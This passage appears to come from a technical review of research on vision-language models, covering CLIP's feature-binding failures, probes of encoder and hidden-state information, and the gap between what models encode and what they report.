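The first bracket is the change in the image vector when the colours swap, and the second is the change in the text vector. The product is zero if either vector stays the same, which would be a representation gap for the link between colour and shape. It is also zero if both vectors change but in perpendicular directions, in which case both encoders have recorded the link but the comparison doesn't use it. The scores are the same in all these cases, so a matching test can't distinguish them.

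### The bag-of-words finding

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, and each caption has its own picture. One pair contrasts plants around a lightbulb with a lightbulb around plants. The text score counts pairs where a model picks the right caption for both pictures, the image score counts pairs where it picks the right picture for both captions, and the group score counts pairs where it does both.

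| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8% |

CLIP's image and group scores are below chance, which insensitivity to word order alone would not explain. If one picture scores higher than the other with both captions, the model fails the image score even if its scores depend on word order. Thrush and colleagues saw this pattern in pictures from the same photo series, where most models had a group score of zero. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) argues that the group score systematically underestimates models. It proposes giving credit whenever the correct pairing has the higher total score, which is the inequality above and which random guessing would satisfy half the time. Some items also test more than binding, such as one where the caption "it starts with Z and ends with A" describes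 a zebra.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) ran a larger and narrower test in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. In each of its 28,748 items, a model is given a photograph and must choose between a true caption and one with the adjectives swapped. For a picture of a crouched cat and an open door, for example, the false caption describes an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. BLIP was right 88% of the time, so not all image–text models had this weakness.

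Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute CLIP's difficulty in matching attributes to objects to the way it is trained. Each training step scores every picture in a batch against every caption and adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score highest. A batch hardly ever contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so the encoders can do well without learning which attribute belongs to which object. As evidence, they shuffled the words of captions in standard retrieval tests, and most models lost little accuracy. When they fine-tuned CLIP with rearranged captions and similar-looking pictures in each batch, its score on attributes rose to 71%.

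This is good evidence about behaviour and incentives. The paper also says that the models "fail to represent" such differences, but matching scores can't establish that.

### What each encoder records

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) examined the two vectors separately. The tests used computer-generated scenes with two coloured objects, either simple solids (the CLEVR dataset) or animals in realistic surroundings (PUG:SPARE). Given a picture, its caption and the same caption with the colours swapped, CLIP chose the right caption 58% of the time for solids and 50% for animals.

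They then trained two linear probes for each type of object, one on image vectors and one on text vectors. The cube probes, for example, each predicted the cube's colour from one vector alone. The test scenes contained combinations of coloured objects that did not appear in the training scenes. The image probes were right 96% of the time for solids and 95% for animals, and the text probes were right 100% of the time for both.

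Koishigarina and colleagues compare these figures with the 12% expected from guessing among eight colours. That baseline is too low, because a bag-of-words vector still contains both colours in the scene. A probe could pick one of the two and be right half the time, or about 56% of the time for solids, where both objects sometimes have the same colour. The researchers also trained encoders from scratch to list the colours in a scene without regard to objects. Probes on those encoders still scored 66% for images of solids and 85% for their captions. CLIP's 100% on captions is a much smaller achievement against that 85% than against 12%.

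In a follow-up study, *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) probed encoders with random weights and recovered both objects in 71% of pictures and 60% of captions, compared with 96% and 100% for CLIP. The probes are therefore strong evidence that CLIP's vectors preserve the link between colour and object, but weaker evidence that CLIP learned to represent it, since much of it can be recovered even from an untrained network.

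A search task gives better evidence that the encoder learns to bind colours to objects. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the image vectors to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. It stayed above 80% accuracy with up to 35 objects, while a classifier on an untrained encoder remained at chance. In principle, a classifier could solve this task without binding by using exact counts of red objects and cubes, since the red objects outnumber the cubes only when the red sphere is present. With 35 objects, though, the vector would have to record both counts almost without error.

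### A correction with one matrix

If both encoders record which colour belongs to which object and only the comparison fails to use this information, a small change to the comparison should help. Koishigarina and colleagues froze both encoders and multiplied the text vector by a trained matrix A, making the score i · At. The matrix has about 590,000 entries, compared with CLIP's 428 million weights. They trained A on matching pairs, with colour-swapped captions as wrong answers. For photographs, they trained it on ordinary captions with shuffled nouns and adjectives, then tested it on the attribute items of Yuksekgonul and colleagues and the swapped captions in the SugarCrepe benchmark.

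| Choosing between the true and the altered caption | CLIP | CLIP with the matrix | CLIP with its own weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solids | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| Animals | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| Photographs, attributes | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| Photographs, SugarCrepe swaps | 62% | 74% | 75% |

On photographs, the matrix does nearly as well as fine-tuning, but neither comes close to solving the attribute test. The matrix trained on photographs also lowered accuracy at naming the object in ImageNet pictures from 56% to 46%.

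The matrix can't add information about the caption, so the text vector must already have contained the link between "red" and "cube". But training the matrix also involves matching directions in the text vectors to directions in the image vectors. This correspondence may not have existed beforehand and may instead be learned from the training pairs, separately for each coloured object.

A harder test suggests that this is what happened. When the training data left out certain coloured objects, such as every brown cube, the corrected model scored 1.29% on scenes that contained them. When the training data included every coloured object, it scored 94.3% on the same kind of scene. Koishigarina and colleagues blame the reduced variety of the training data, which is plausible, since even fully fine-tuned CLIP scored only 0.25% on the harder test. But if the matrix had only uncovered a general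 correspondence that already existed, that correspondence should have carried over to brown cubes. The matrix seems to have uncovered a link between colour and object that was already in each vector, but to have created much of the correspondence between the image and text vectors.

### Why the correction does not generalise

The follow-up study offers an explanation. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly a sum of vectors for whole objects:

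scene ≈ (red cube) + (blue ball)

Sums of this kind accounted for 75–84% of the variation in image vectors and at least 90% of the variation in text vectors. Subtracting the two object vectors from the image vector reduced the accuracy of object probes from 96% to 1%, but subtracting separate vectors for the colours and shapes reduced it only to 85%.

They then looked for a rule that produces the vector for "red cube" from "red" and "cube". They trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of colours and shapes, and tested them on coloured objects absent from training. Probes could read the right individual colours and shapes from at least 97% of the predicted vectors, but the right coloured objects from only 17% for images and 21% for text. Each encoder appears to hold something like a separate entry for every coloured object. If so, nothing guarantees that the two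 encoders' entries correspond, and learning the correspondence for red cubes helps little with brown ones. This result depends on the type of network used to look for a rule, although two other methods did no better.

*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) sets out to prove that no shared space of CLIP's kind can be ideal. Uselis and colleagues reject the idea that recognising features and binding them are fundamentally at odds. They trained small two-encoder models from scratch on artificial scenes, and with enough variety these models matched objects that they had never met in training. With 125,000 possible objects, raising the share seen in training from 30% to 40% took accuracy from below chance to nearly perfect. Rules that multiply features as well as adding them described these models well. In its simplest form, such a rule is

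(red cube) = red + cube + red′ × cube′

where red′ and cube′ are second vectors for the same features, multiplied number by number. Swapping the colours of a cube and a ball leaves the sums unchanged but alters the products. CLIP's own vectors did not fit a rule of this type.

### Interference between objects

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, trace binding errors to a different cause. They start from the binding problem in psychology and neuroscience. A system that represents every object with the same set of features can describe new combinations efficiently, but it can mix up the features of objects it processes at the same time. People make such mistakes too when they have to judge a display very quickly, and may report a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle. Given time, they avoid this by attending to one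 object at a time.

Campbell and colleagues tested four VLMs: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models always detected a single green shape among up to 50 red ones. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. Counting accuracy was high up to five objects and fell sharply from six. It was lowest when all the objects looked the same and highest when each had its own colour and shape.

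The most specific evidence comes from a task that required the models to list every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. The researchers counted "feature triplets", such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which could lead a model to report a yellow X. Errors rose with both the number of triplets and the number of objects. However, missing objects also raised the error score, and scenes with many triplets vary less in colour and shape, which made counting harder too. Some of the rise may therefore reflect miscounting.

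GPT-4v listed the features of three pairs of objects correctly in 85% of trials when one image showed them all, and in 100% when each pair had its own image. This is consistent with interference, though separate images may also have given each object more patches. All of these experiments measure only the models' answers. The models were closed, so nobody could check their hidden states for interference.

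### What happens as objects are added

The two accounts make different predictions.

| Condition | If the two vectors are misaligned | If objects interfere | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | Matching fails, probes succeed | Few errors | CLIP matches at chance; probes reach 95–100% |
| More objects | Probes stay accurate | Probes and answers both get worse | Text probes stay above 80%; image probes fall from about 90% to 60%; VLMs' answers get worse |
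| Objects that share features | No added difficulty | More errors | VLMs make more errors; edits to CLIP's vectors fail more often |

The first row favours misalignment as the cause of CLIP's failures on captions, because the failures are already fully present with only two objects. The evidence in the second row is mixed. Koishigarina and colleagues increased the number of solids from two to ten and counted a probe as correct only if it named the colours of every solid of a given shape, such as all the cubes. That gets harder as the number of cubes grows, but the text probes were scored the same way and their accuracy fell much less, so the image vectors must be losing some of the links between colours and objects.

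*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured such a loss in bits. Each picture contained 18 coloured shapes out of a possible 64, which left 39.9 bits of uncertainty about which were present. The best probe recovered 19.4 bits, or 48.5%, from the summary vector of DINOv2, a vision encoder, while a linear probe recovered 14.3%. A related test on CLIP excluded what could be inferred from knowing the colours and shapes separately. The share recovered was 47.7%, or 56.4% for a version of CLIP that takes larger images. These figures are lower limits on the information present, so the true loss could be smaller. Still, the claim that CLIP "does not lack binding information" is much better supported for two objects than for eighteen.

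The third row concerns interference within CLIP itself. Uselis and colleagues edited scene vectors by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. For solids, the edited vector was closest to the intended scene every time if the two original objects had no feature in common, but only 38% of the time if they shared a colour or shape. The researchers suggest that the cause is interference of the kind Campbell and colleagues describe. Misalignment and interference can therefore occur in the same model.

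### Binding inside vision-language models

Most VLMs that generate text use the patch vectors instead of a single summary vector, and the patch vectors preserve the links between colours and objects much better. Huang and colleagues recovered 92.2% of the binding information from DINOv2's patch vectors. If other encoders are similar, crowding in the summary vector can't explain the errors Campbell and colleagues observed, and the cause must be later in the model.

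Researchers have since looked inside open VLMs. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that these models keep objects apart with a kind of index based on location and independent of the object's appearance. They traced binding errors to failures of this indexing. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-VL-7B searches for a green T among green Ls and red Ts, and attributed its errors to interference in attention between objects with overlapping representations.

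These results support Campbell and colleagues on the cause of errors in generative models, and the evidence now includes hidden states as well as answers. The results do not show that the links are absent. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that VLMs bind objects to places using signals about the objects' order, which come mainly from the vision encoder and partly from the language model. Amplifying these signals corrected binding failures on natural images. In those cases, the signals were already present and the later layers could use them, but the signals were too weak to determine the answer. Such a failure is closer to a reasoning gap than to a representation gap, even though the remedy changes the representation.

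## Sights and sounds the model encodes but does not report

CLIP's matching scores understated what its two encoders record, and the same can happen to a vision encoder's information when the encoder feeds a language model. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested VLMs on six visual tasks, then attempted the same tasks using only the vectors from each VLM's own encoder. The vectors alone gave better results on every task.

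The main tests used four VLMs from the Prismatic family, which share a design and a language model (Vicuna 7B) but have different encoders. CLIP and SigLIP learned from captioned images, DINOv2 from images alone, and the fourth encoder from images labelled by category. Fu and colleagues report that training changed only the adapter, so each VLM contained an exact copy of the encoder they tested separately.

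In three of the tasks, one picture has a marked point and a second picture has four, labelled A to D. The model has to pick the one that corresponds to the point in the first picture. The matching point may be on the same part of another animal, at the same spot in a scene under different light, or on a part with the same function, such as a handle. In the remaining tasks, the model has to say which of two objects is nearer the camera, which of two paintings shares the style of a third, or which of several pictures shows a different object.

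For the point-matching tasks, the direct readout needs no training. The researchers took the encoder's vectors at the marked points and chose the option with the highest cosine similarity to the reference point. They used similar comparisons for style and for the odd one out. Only the depth task needed a trained network, which estimated distances from the encoder's layers. These are the results for DINOv2:

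| Task | Chance | Encoder readout | VLM | VLM with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part of an object | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Same spot in a scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Nearer object | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Same art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Odd one out | 32.5% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

DINOv2 had the best readout of the four encoders on five tasks, but the VLM built on it was not the best on any of them. Fu and colleagues found the same kind of drop in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model.

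The comparison favours the readout, however, because the researchers located the marked points for it and specified what to compare. The VLM had to find small letters in two pictures joined into one low-resolution image, work out which comparison the question required, and give its answer as a letter. The readout therefore shows that the components are present, but not that the VLM had linked them. Some of the gap may also come from the VLM's trouble reading the markers.

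### Which part limits the answer

Fu and colleagues first checked whether the adapter or the language model destroys visual information. They repeated the readout at the image positions in each layer for four of the tasks. Accuracy declined little before the last layer, where it fell sharply for DINOv2 on function and art style. As with the shape-counting network, a loss that late cannot explain wrong answers.

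They then tested whether the prompt caused the failure. They placed one, five or ten trainable vectors before the question and trained them on 1,000 examples, leaving the model unchanged. This is a stronger test than rewording the question by hand, because the vectors don't have to correspond to words. Accuracy rose only slightly, and adding more vectors soon stopped helping.

Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the adapter and the language model separately, keeping the amount of tuning equal. Tuning the language model gave the highest accuracy on most tasks, though it helped little with the odd-one-out task. It also made the model attend to the marked points, which no layer of the original model had done consistently. That suggests the original model often failed to bring the relevant vectors together.

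The original VLMs also favoured certain answer letters, in similar proportions with or without a picture. Fu and colleagues measured this bias as half the sum of the absolute differences between how often the model chose each letter and how often that letter was correct. For matching object parts, the bias was 0.337 in the original model, 0.393 after tuning the encoder, 0.391 after tuning the adapter and 0.078 after tuning the language model. On the depth task, tuning the language model raised the bias from 0.043 to 0.103. A low bias is only weak evidence of better vision, because a model that guessed all the letters equally often would also have a low bias.

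The part that benefits most from tuning isn't necessarily the part at fault. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports that in three CLIP-based VLMs, the language model could largely make up for visual representations that the researchers had deliberately weakened. A tuned language model might likewise make up for a poor encoder. That is less likely here because the layer-by-layer readouts showed that the vectors were already good enough for a simple comparison.

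### Things without names

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language models fail to use vectors that a simple comparison can use because VLMs tend to solve visual questions by naming what is in the picture and then comparing the names. This works for a bicycle's pedal, but most people have no word for the joint between its head tube and top tube.

They sorted about 23,000 questions on matching object parts by whether the reference point had an ordinary name. They also built tests with common shapes and random squiggles, and with the faces of celebrities and unknown people. For each test, they compared a similarity readout from the language model's best layer with the model's answers, given either directly or after written reasoning. The last column shows how many percentage points the readout scored above the better of these two ways of answering for Qwen3-VL-8B.

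| Items to match | Direct answer | After written reasoning | Readout | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with names | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% | 3.3 |
| Object parts without names | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% | 13.7 |
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% | 29.0 |
| Celebrities' faces | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% | 7.6 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% | 8.4 |

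Written reasoning made the model worse at matching squiggles, apparently because the model relied on descriptions it had invented. But squiggles also look more alike than a star and a circle do, so the two sets of shapes differ in more than their names. The two sets of faces were better matched because the researchers made both with the same image generator and kept to one demographic group. For this model, the lead was almost the same for both sets of faces.

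A training experiment gives stronger evidence, because it compares the same squiggles before and after the model learns names for them. Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B to name each squiggle from a single picture, so the training never required it to match shapes across two pictures. Its matching accuracy then rose from 29.0% to 62.8% with random strings as names, 70.2% with people's names and 86.0% with ordinary nouns. Gemma 3 4B also improved with all three kinds of name, but most with random strings.

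The 86.0% is higher than the 74.2% the readout reached before training, so learning the names must have changed the model's hidden states or taught it a better comparison than cosine similarity.

The model did not need names to match shapes. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-VL-2B to match squiggles, using 1,000 pairs of images, its accuracy rose from 28.8% to 98.7% on new squiggles of similar complexity, and from 28.6% to 90.5% on medium-sized mazes, which were absent from the training data. The model had learned no names for the mazes, so it probably compared the shapes more directly. These results suggest that models rely on names because ordinary training encourages it, not because they are unable to learn another way.

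### Counts that do not reach the answer

Readouts at image positions do not show whether the information reaches the position that produces the answer. Counting studies can test this by training probes on the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* with four VLMs of up to 8 billion parameters. They used artificial pictures of one to nine objects and trained some probes to predict the true count and others to predict the model's answer.

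All the probes except one very simple type scored above 80% on average on a measure that combines precision and recall. Scores levelled off in earlier layers for probes of the true count than for probes of the model's answer, so the true count seems readable before the answer has formed.

All the objects had a fixed size on a white background, so the coloured area grew with their number. A probe could therefore score well partly by using the area, which weakens the evidence that the model encodes the count. Varying the sizes so that area and number were unrelated would test this.

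El-Shangiti and colleagues also compared the hidden-state directions that the two sets of probes use. The directions were close to perpendicular for the non-linear probes and partly aligned for the linear ones. They take this to mean that the count is present but poorly connected to the answer. But random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular. A useful baseline would be two probes trained separately to predict the same count.

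To test whether the probe's directions affect the answer, they changed the hidden state h of InternVL2-1B:

h′ = h + α r (w_true − w_answered) / |w_true − w_answered|

Here w_true and w_answered are the probe's weights for the correct count and for the count the model first gave. r is the typical size of the numbers in h, and α sets the strength of the push. On one set of pictures, the push raised accuracy from about 27% to 46%. Pushing in random directions did not help, and at higher strengths it lowered accuracy.

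The directions therefore influence the answer. But the formula contains the correct count, so the researchers were supplying information the model was supposed to have. A fairer test would push towards whatever count the probe reads, right or wrong. Any gain would then come from information already in the hidden state.

In a second intervention, they used a probe to detect likely errors and told the model that those answers were wrong. On the same pictures, accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8% for InternVL2-1B and from 34.6% to 50.2% for InternVL2-4B. The smaller model would have gained more, about nine points, by guessing at random among the other eight counts each time it was wrong. The larger model's gain of almost 16 points is too big to be explained by guessing, so it is better evidence that the model could use more of what it had encoded.

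Two other studies found similar gaps. In *RepProbe* (2026), a linear probe trained on 1,000 video clips counted repeated actions more accurately than the video models did. The probe used the same last-layer state from which each model produces its answer, so that layer still encoded the count. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined individual errors on pictures where the familiar count was wrong. When Qwen models gave the familiar count, a probe at some middle layer had favoured the true count in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. In the remaining cases, the true count was not readable by the study's standard, so those errors may have begun earlier.

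*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) suggests why a language model might encode a count without learning to report it. In training text, digits mostly appear in dates, lists and other contexts that don't involve counting. The directions that make the model output a digit are therefore poorly aligned with the direction that records a count. Fine-tuning on counting improved this alignment by a factor of 3.2, whereas fine-tuning on arithmetic, which also uses digits, had almost no effect. A model seems to need training in reporting the particular kind of information.

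### A text-trained decoder on unfamiliar signals

Billa turns this idea into a general theory. Suppose Z is the set of vectors the adapter outputs for a voice recording, and S is the speaker's emotion. An ideal decoder, built with exact knowledge of how each emotion affects Z, could extract all of the mutual information I(Z;S).

Billa treats a language model trained mostly on text as a mismatched decoder for sounds and images. In engineering, a mismatched decoder is a receiver that applies a fixed rule to signals the rule does not fit, such as a receiver tuned for one kind of noise but used on a line with another. Generalised mutual information (GMI) measures how much information such a receiver can still extract.

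An ideal reader starts with a probability p(S) for the true emotion and raises it to p(S|Z) after receiving Z. Averaged over recordings, the gain in bits is

I(Z;S) = average of log₂ [ p(S|Z) / p(S) ]

The language model instead gives each possible emotion s a score q(s,Z). Weighting the scores by the starting probabilities and making them sum to 1 gives

r(s|Z) = p(s) q(s,Z) / Σ p(s′) q(s′,Z)

where the sum runs over all the emotions s′. The information available through this rule is

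GMI = average of log₂ [ r(S|Z) / p(S) ]

(The standard definition also lets the scores be rescaled to make the GMI as large as possible.) Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives what Billa calls the accessibility gap:

Δ = I(Z;S) − GMI = average of log₂ [ p(S|Z) / r(S|Z) ]

The p(S) terms cancel, leaving an average that is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities match the ideal reader's.

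Six equally likely emotions carry log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of uncertainty. If Z identifies the emotion perfectly but the model always gives the correct one a probability of one third, then I = 2.58 bits, GMI = log₂ 2 = 1 bit and Δ = 1.58 bits. Z contains those 1.58 bits, but the model cannot use them under its current scoring rule.

Billa's formula for GMI seems to contain a slip. It compares each hidden state with alternatives drawn from cases with the same correct answer, so GMI as defined can never be positive. The standard definition uses alternatives drawn regardless of the answer, and Billa's main proof seems to work for it with small changes.

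The proof concerns how much GMI can change when the input is speech or images instead of text:

|GMI(text) − GMI(other modality)| ≤ (1 + e^(LD)) L W

W is the average distance between the two sets of hidden states when they are paired as closely as possible. L is the most the model's log-score can change per unit of distance. D is the largest distance between any two hidden states.

This bound is too loose to rule anything out for the models tested. LD ranges from about 10 to 150, so the exponential is enormous. A refined version reduces the first factor to between about 20 and 1,100, but LW is at least 13.4 in every model. The product of the two is therefore well over 200 nats even at its smallest (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while choosing one item from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes only about 12 nats. The bound is also an upper limit on the difference, so it could not show that any information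 is inaccessible.

Billa acknowledges that the bound is loose, especially for speech, and proposes using LW to rank models by how badly they are affected. The measurements don't support this either. On the same recordings, LW was 162 for the speech model Ultravox and 19.1 for Qwen2-Audio, but a probe's accuracy at identifying the speaker fell less in Ultravox (8%) than in Qwen2-Audio (39%) between the adapter and the last layer. The definition of Δ is useful, but the theory does not yet predict its size.

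### Five models, layer by layer

Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio use the same type of speech encoder with different language models. LLaVA uses CLIP, and two Prismatic VLMs use DINOv2 and SigLIP. Billa's probes give mixed results on what information these models retain.

| Model and fact | Chance | Encoder | Adapter | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox, word spoken | 2% | 42.2% | 27.9% | 57.0% | 53.5% |
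| Ultravox, emotion | 17% | 67.9% | 62.1% | 60.3% | 55.7% |
| Ultravox, speaker (91 actors) | 1% | 50.8% | 19.6% | 20.4% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio, emotion | 17% | 86.6% | 87.4% | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio, speaker (40 readers) | 2.5% | 98.0% | 96.1% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
| LLaVA, object category | 1% | 78.4% | 77.0% | 79.3% | 80.8% |
| Prismatic with DINOv2, object category | 1% | 79.5% | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
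| Prismatic with SigLIP, object category | 1% | 81.3% | 80.4% | 81.1% | 81.9% |

Emotion and object category remain readable throughout, so Billa is right that much information reaches the last layer. But "preserved" is too strong for the speaker's identity. In Ultravox, most of the drop occurs at the adapter, before the language model. These probes can't show whether the identity is lost or only harder to read, but a representation gap is a real possibility.

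Billa then tested whether the unfamiliar part of the signal disturbs the language model. The method finds the directions along which the adapter's output varies most, and counts a direction as modality-specific if text varies less than half as much along it as the images or speech do. In the Prismatic model with DINOv2, 53 of the top 100 directions were modality-specific and accounted for 71.0% of the variance. Removing them lowered the model's loss (its error in predicting text) by 11.1%. Removing the other 47, which were text-aligned and accounted for the remaining 29.0%, had no detectable effect.

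Deleting most of the variation in a picture's representation thus made the model better at predicting text. Removing 53 random directions also lowered the loss, by 5.1%. About half of those directions would be modality-specific, so this is roughly what Billa's account predicts. The result also fits a simpler account, that removing more variance helps more, since the random directions held 39.1% of the variance. The best test would compare modality-specific and text-aligned directions that hold equal shares of the variance.

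The effect was much smaller in the speech models, at 1.4% for Ultravox and 0.1% for Qwen2-Audio. The removed directions may still be useful for other tasks, even if removing them lowers the loss on text. If the text never depends on where things are in the picture, deleting the directions that record position doesn't raise the loss, but it could still make the model answer a question about position incorrectly.

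The two Prismatic models differ only in their encoders, which allows a closer comparison. SigLIP learned from captions, so Billa expected the language model to make better use of its vectors than of DINOv2's. Between the adapter and the last layer, a probe for the number of objects improved from 59.8% to 64.7% with SigLIP and from 59.4% to 61.4% with DINOv2. The relative gains were almost the same for a probe of how spread out the objects were (4.8% with SigLIP and 4.7% with DINOv2), and probes for words from the captions improved more with DINOv2.

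Billa concludes that the language model's scoring rule is the bottleneck, but this comparison varies the encoder, so it cannot isolate the effect of the scoring rule. It also measures what a probe can decode, not what the model reports. Fu and colleagues tested Prismatic models with the same two encoders, and their results suggest that training the encoder on captions helps little. The SigLIP version scored 30.4% on matching object parts, slightly below the 31.5% it scored with a blank image. A caption-trained encoder also does not guarantee directions familiar to the language model, since 71.9% of the variance in LLaVA, which uses CLIP, was modality-specific.

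All five models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Billa argues that the theory applies at any size, but the gap may shrink in larger models. In Shahgir and colleagues' squiggle test, the readout beat Qwen3-VL's answers by 45.2 points at 2 billion parameters, 43.3 at 4 billion and 29.0 at 8 billion.

### Does fine-tuning uncover an ability or teach it?

Billa's best evidence that a language model can use the neglected information is the emotion experiment described earlier, which used the speech model Ultravox. The data were 7,442 clips of 91 actors, with about a fifth held back for testing. Billa trained only small additions to the language model's attention weights, a method called LoRA.

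| Measure of emotion in Ultravox | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Probe at the last layer | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Probe at the adapter (unchanged) | 62.1% | 62.1% |

Training improved the accuracy of the answers by 44.5 points and that of the last-layer probe by only 7.5. The probe was 38.4 points ahead of the answers before training and 1.4 points ahead afterwards. Most of the improvement in the answers therefore came from using information that was already readable. The hidden states also changed somewhat, since the probe's accuracy rose to about the level already available at the adapter.

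This is better evidence than a probe alone could give. The tuned model received all its information about a new voice through the same encoder and adapter as before, so their output must already have contained enough information for 61.8% accuracy. Missing information at the adapter therefore cannot explain the original model's failure to reach that accuracy.

It is unclear whether the model could already recognise emotions before fine-tuning. As in the BlindTest comparison, the probe had learned from labelled examples and the original model had not. Once the model was also trained on labels, the two scores were nearly equal. The original gap may therefore reflect the difference in training as much as a hidden ability. Training can add a lot. When Shahgir and colleagues taught a model random names, which it could not have known beforehand, its accuracy at matching squiggles more than doubled.

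Measuring accuracy after training on different numbers of clips would help to separate the two explanations. If Ultravox already grouped voices by emotion and lacked only the connection between the groups and the six words, a few dozen labelled clips might be enough to teach it. There are 6! = 720 ways to pair six groups with six words, so the correct pairing is only about 9.5 bits of information. If accuracy kept rising over thousands of clips, the training would probably be teaching the model to distinguish the emotions as well. Billa reports only the result with the full training set.

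A researcher could try a simpler check first. The original model answered "neutral" to most clips, so the researcher could subtract each emotion's average score over all the clips from its score on each clip, then see whether the right emotions score highest. A large improvement from subtracting only six numbers would point to an output failure. If there were no improvement, the fault would more likely lie deeper in the model.

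Billa froze the encoder, so training could not have improved perception. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) compared tuning only a VLM's language model with tuning its encoder as well. On one dataset, tuning only the language model raised accuracy from 52.1% to 77.5%, and tuning both raised it to 78.6%. The difference between the two tuned results was not statistically significant. This suggests that the encoder was not limiting accuracy, but it does not show whether the language model learned a new skill or began using one it already had.

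Another control is to train the model on an attribute that the encoder lacks. For example, a researcher could add a high or a low tone to each clip, filter both tones out before the clip reaches the encoder, and fine-tune the model to say which tone was added. Accuracy on new clips should stay at chance. If it rose, the model would have to be using some other cue in the clips, and the emotion result could have a similar flaw. Billa does not describe using different actors for the training and test clips, so the model may have learned how particular actors sound when angry and might do worse on actors it has not heard.

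Interventions without training avoid much of this difficulty because they don't change the model's weights. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used attention in a VLM's deeper layers to find the relevant parts of an image, then masked the rest. This improved accuracy in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. The models' attention had already located useful evidence, so the gains are hard to explain as new learning.

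## Concepts left out of the paired training data

Fine-tuning a finished model doesn't show what it could already do, because its earlier training may have included the same material. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) controlled the earlier training. They took a vision model and a language model that each represented a concept, such as a zebra, and trained an adapter between them on image–text pairs without any zebras. The adapter mostly failed to translate the missing concept. If the two models arranged their concepts in similar ways, an adapter that had learned to translate horses, giraffes and many other things should also have translated zebras.

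### The experiment

The small models join an image classifier, ViT-B/16, to GPT-2 small, a text-only language model. Gideoni and colleagues froze both networks and trained only the layers that connect them, using captioned photographs from the COCO dataset. One model writes captions, and the other scores how well an image and a caption match, as CLIP does. The concepts left out of the paired training data were zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella and toothbrush.

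The experiment on the large model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, used ten more concepts, including violin and volcano. The researchers trained three copies, each with five concepts left out of its paired training data. LLaVA normally uses CLIP's image encoder, which has already been trained on captioned images, so they replaced it with an encoder trained only to classify images. They also tuned the language model with LoRA instead of changing all its weights, so that it would be less likely to lose what it had learned in earlier training.

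To remove a concept, the researchers dropped every pair whose text named it or whose image resembled it, as measured by CLIP. This removed at most 9% of the data. They then tested the models on about 100 pictures per concept. The generative models had to use the concept's name in their answer, and the matching model had to pick the right prompt out of 1,000.

| Model | Trained without the concepts | Trained on all the data |
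|---|---|---|
| Matching, small | 3.8% (0.2–9.2%) | 81.0% (47.3–99.4%) |
| Captioning, small | 1.2% (0.0–3.0%) | 84.0% (57.9–98.6%) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% (11.9–32.8%) | 87.3% (80.0–94.1%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals across concepts. They are wide because there are few concepts, but the two columns' intervals don't overlap in any row.

The small captioning model gives the clearest result because its two versions share an encoder and a language model, so the 83-point difference between them must come from the adapter. With a suitable adapter, GPT-2 names zebras without any change to its weights. More flexible adapters did no better on concepts left out of the paired data. A small non-linear network reached 2.0% and an attention layer 2.2%.

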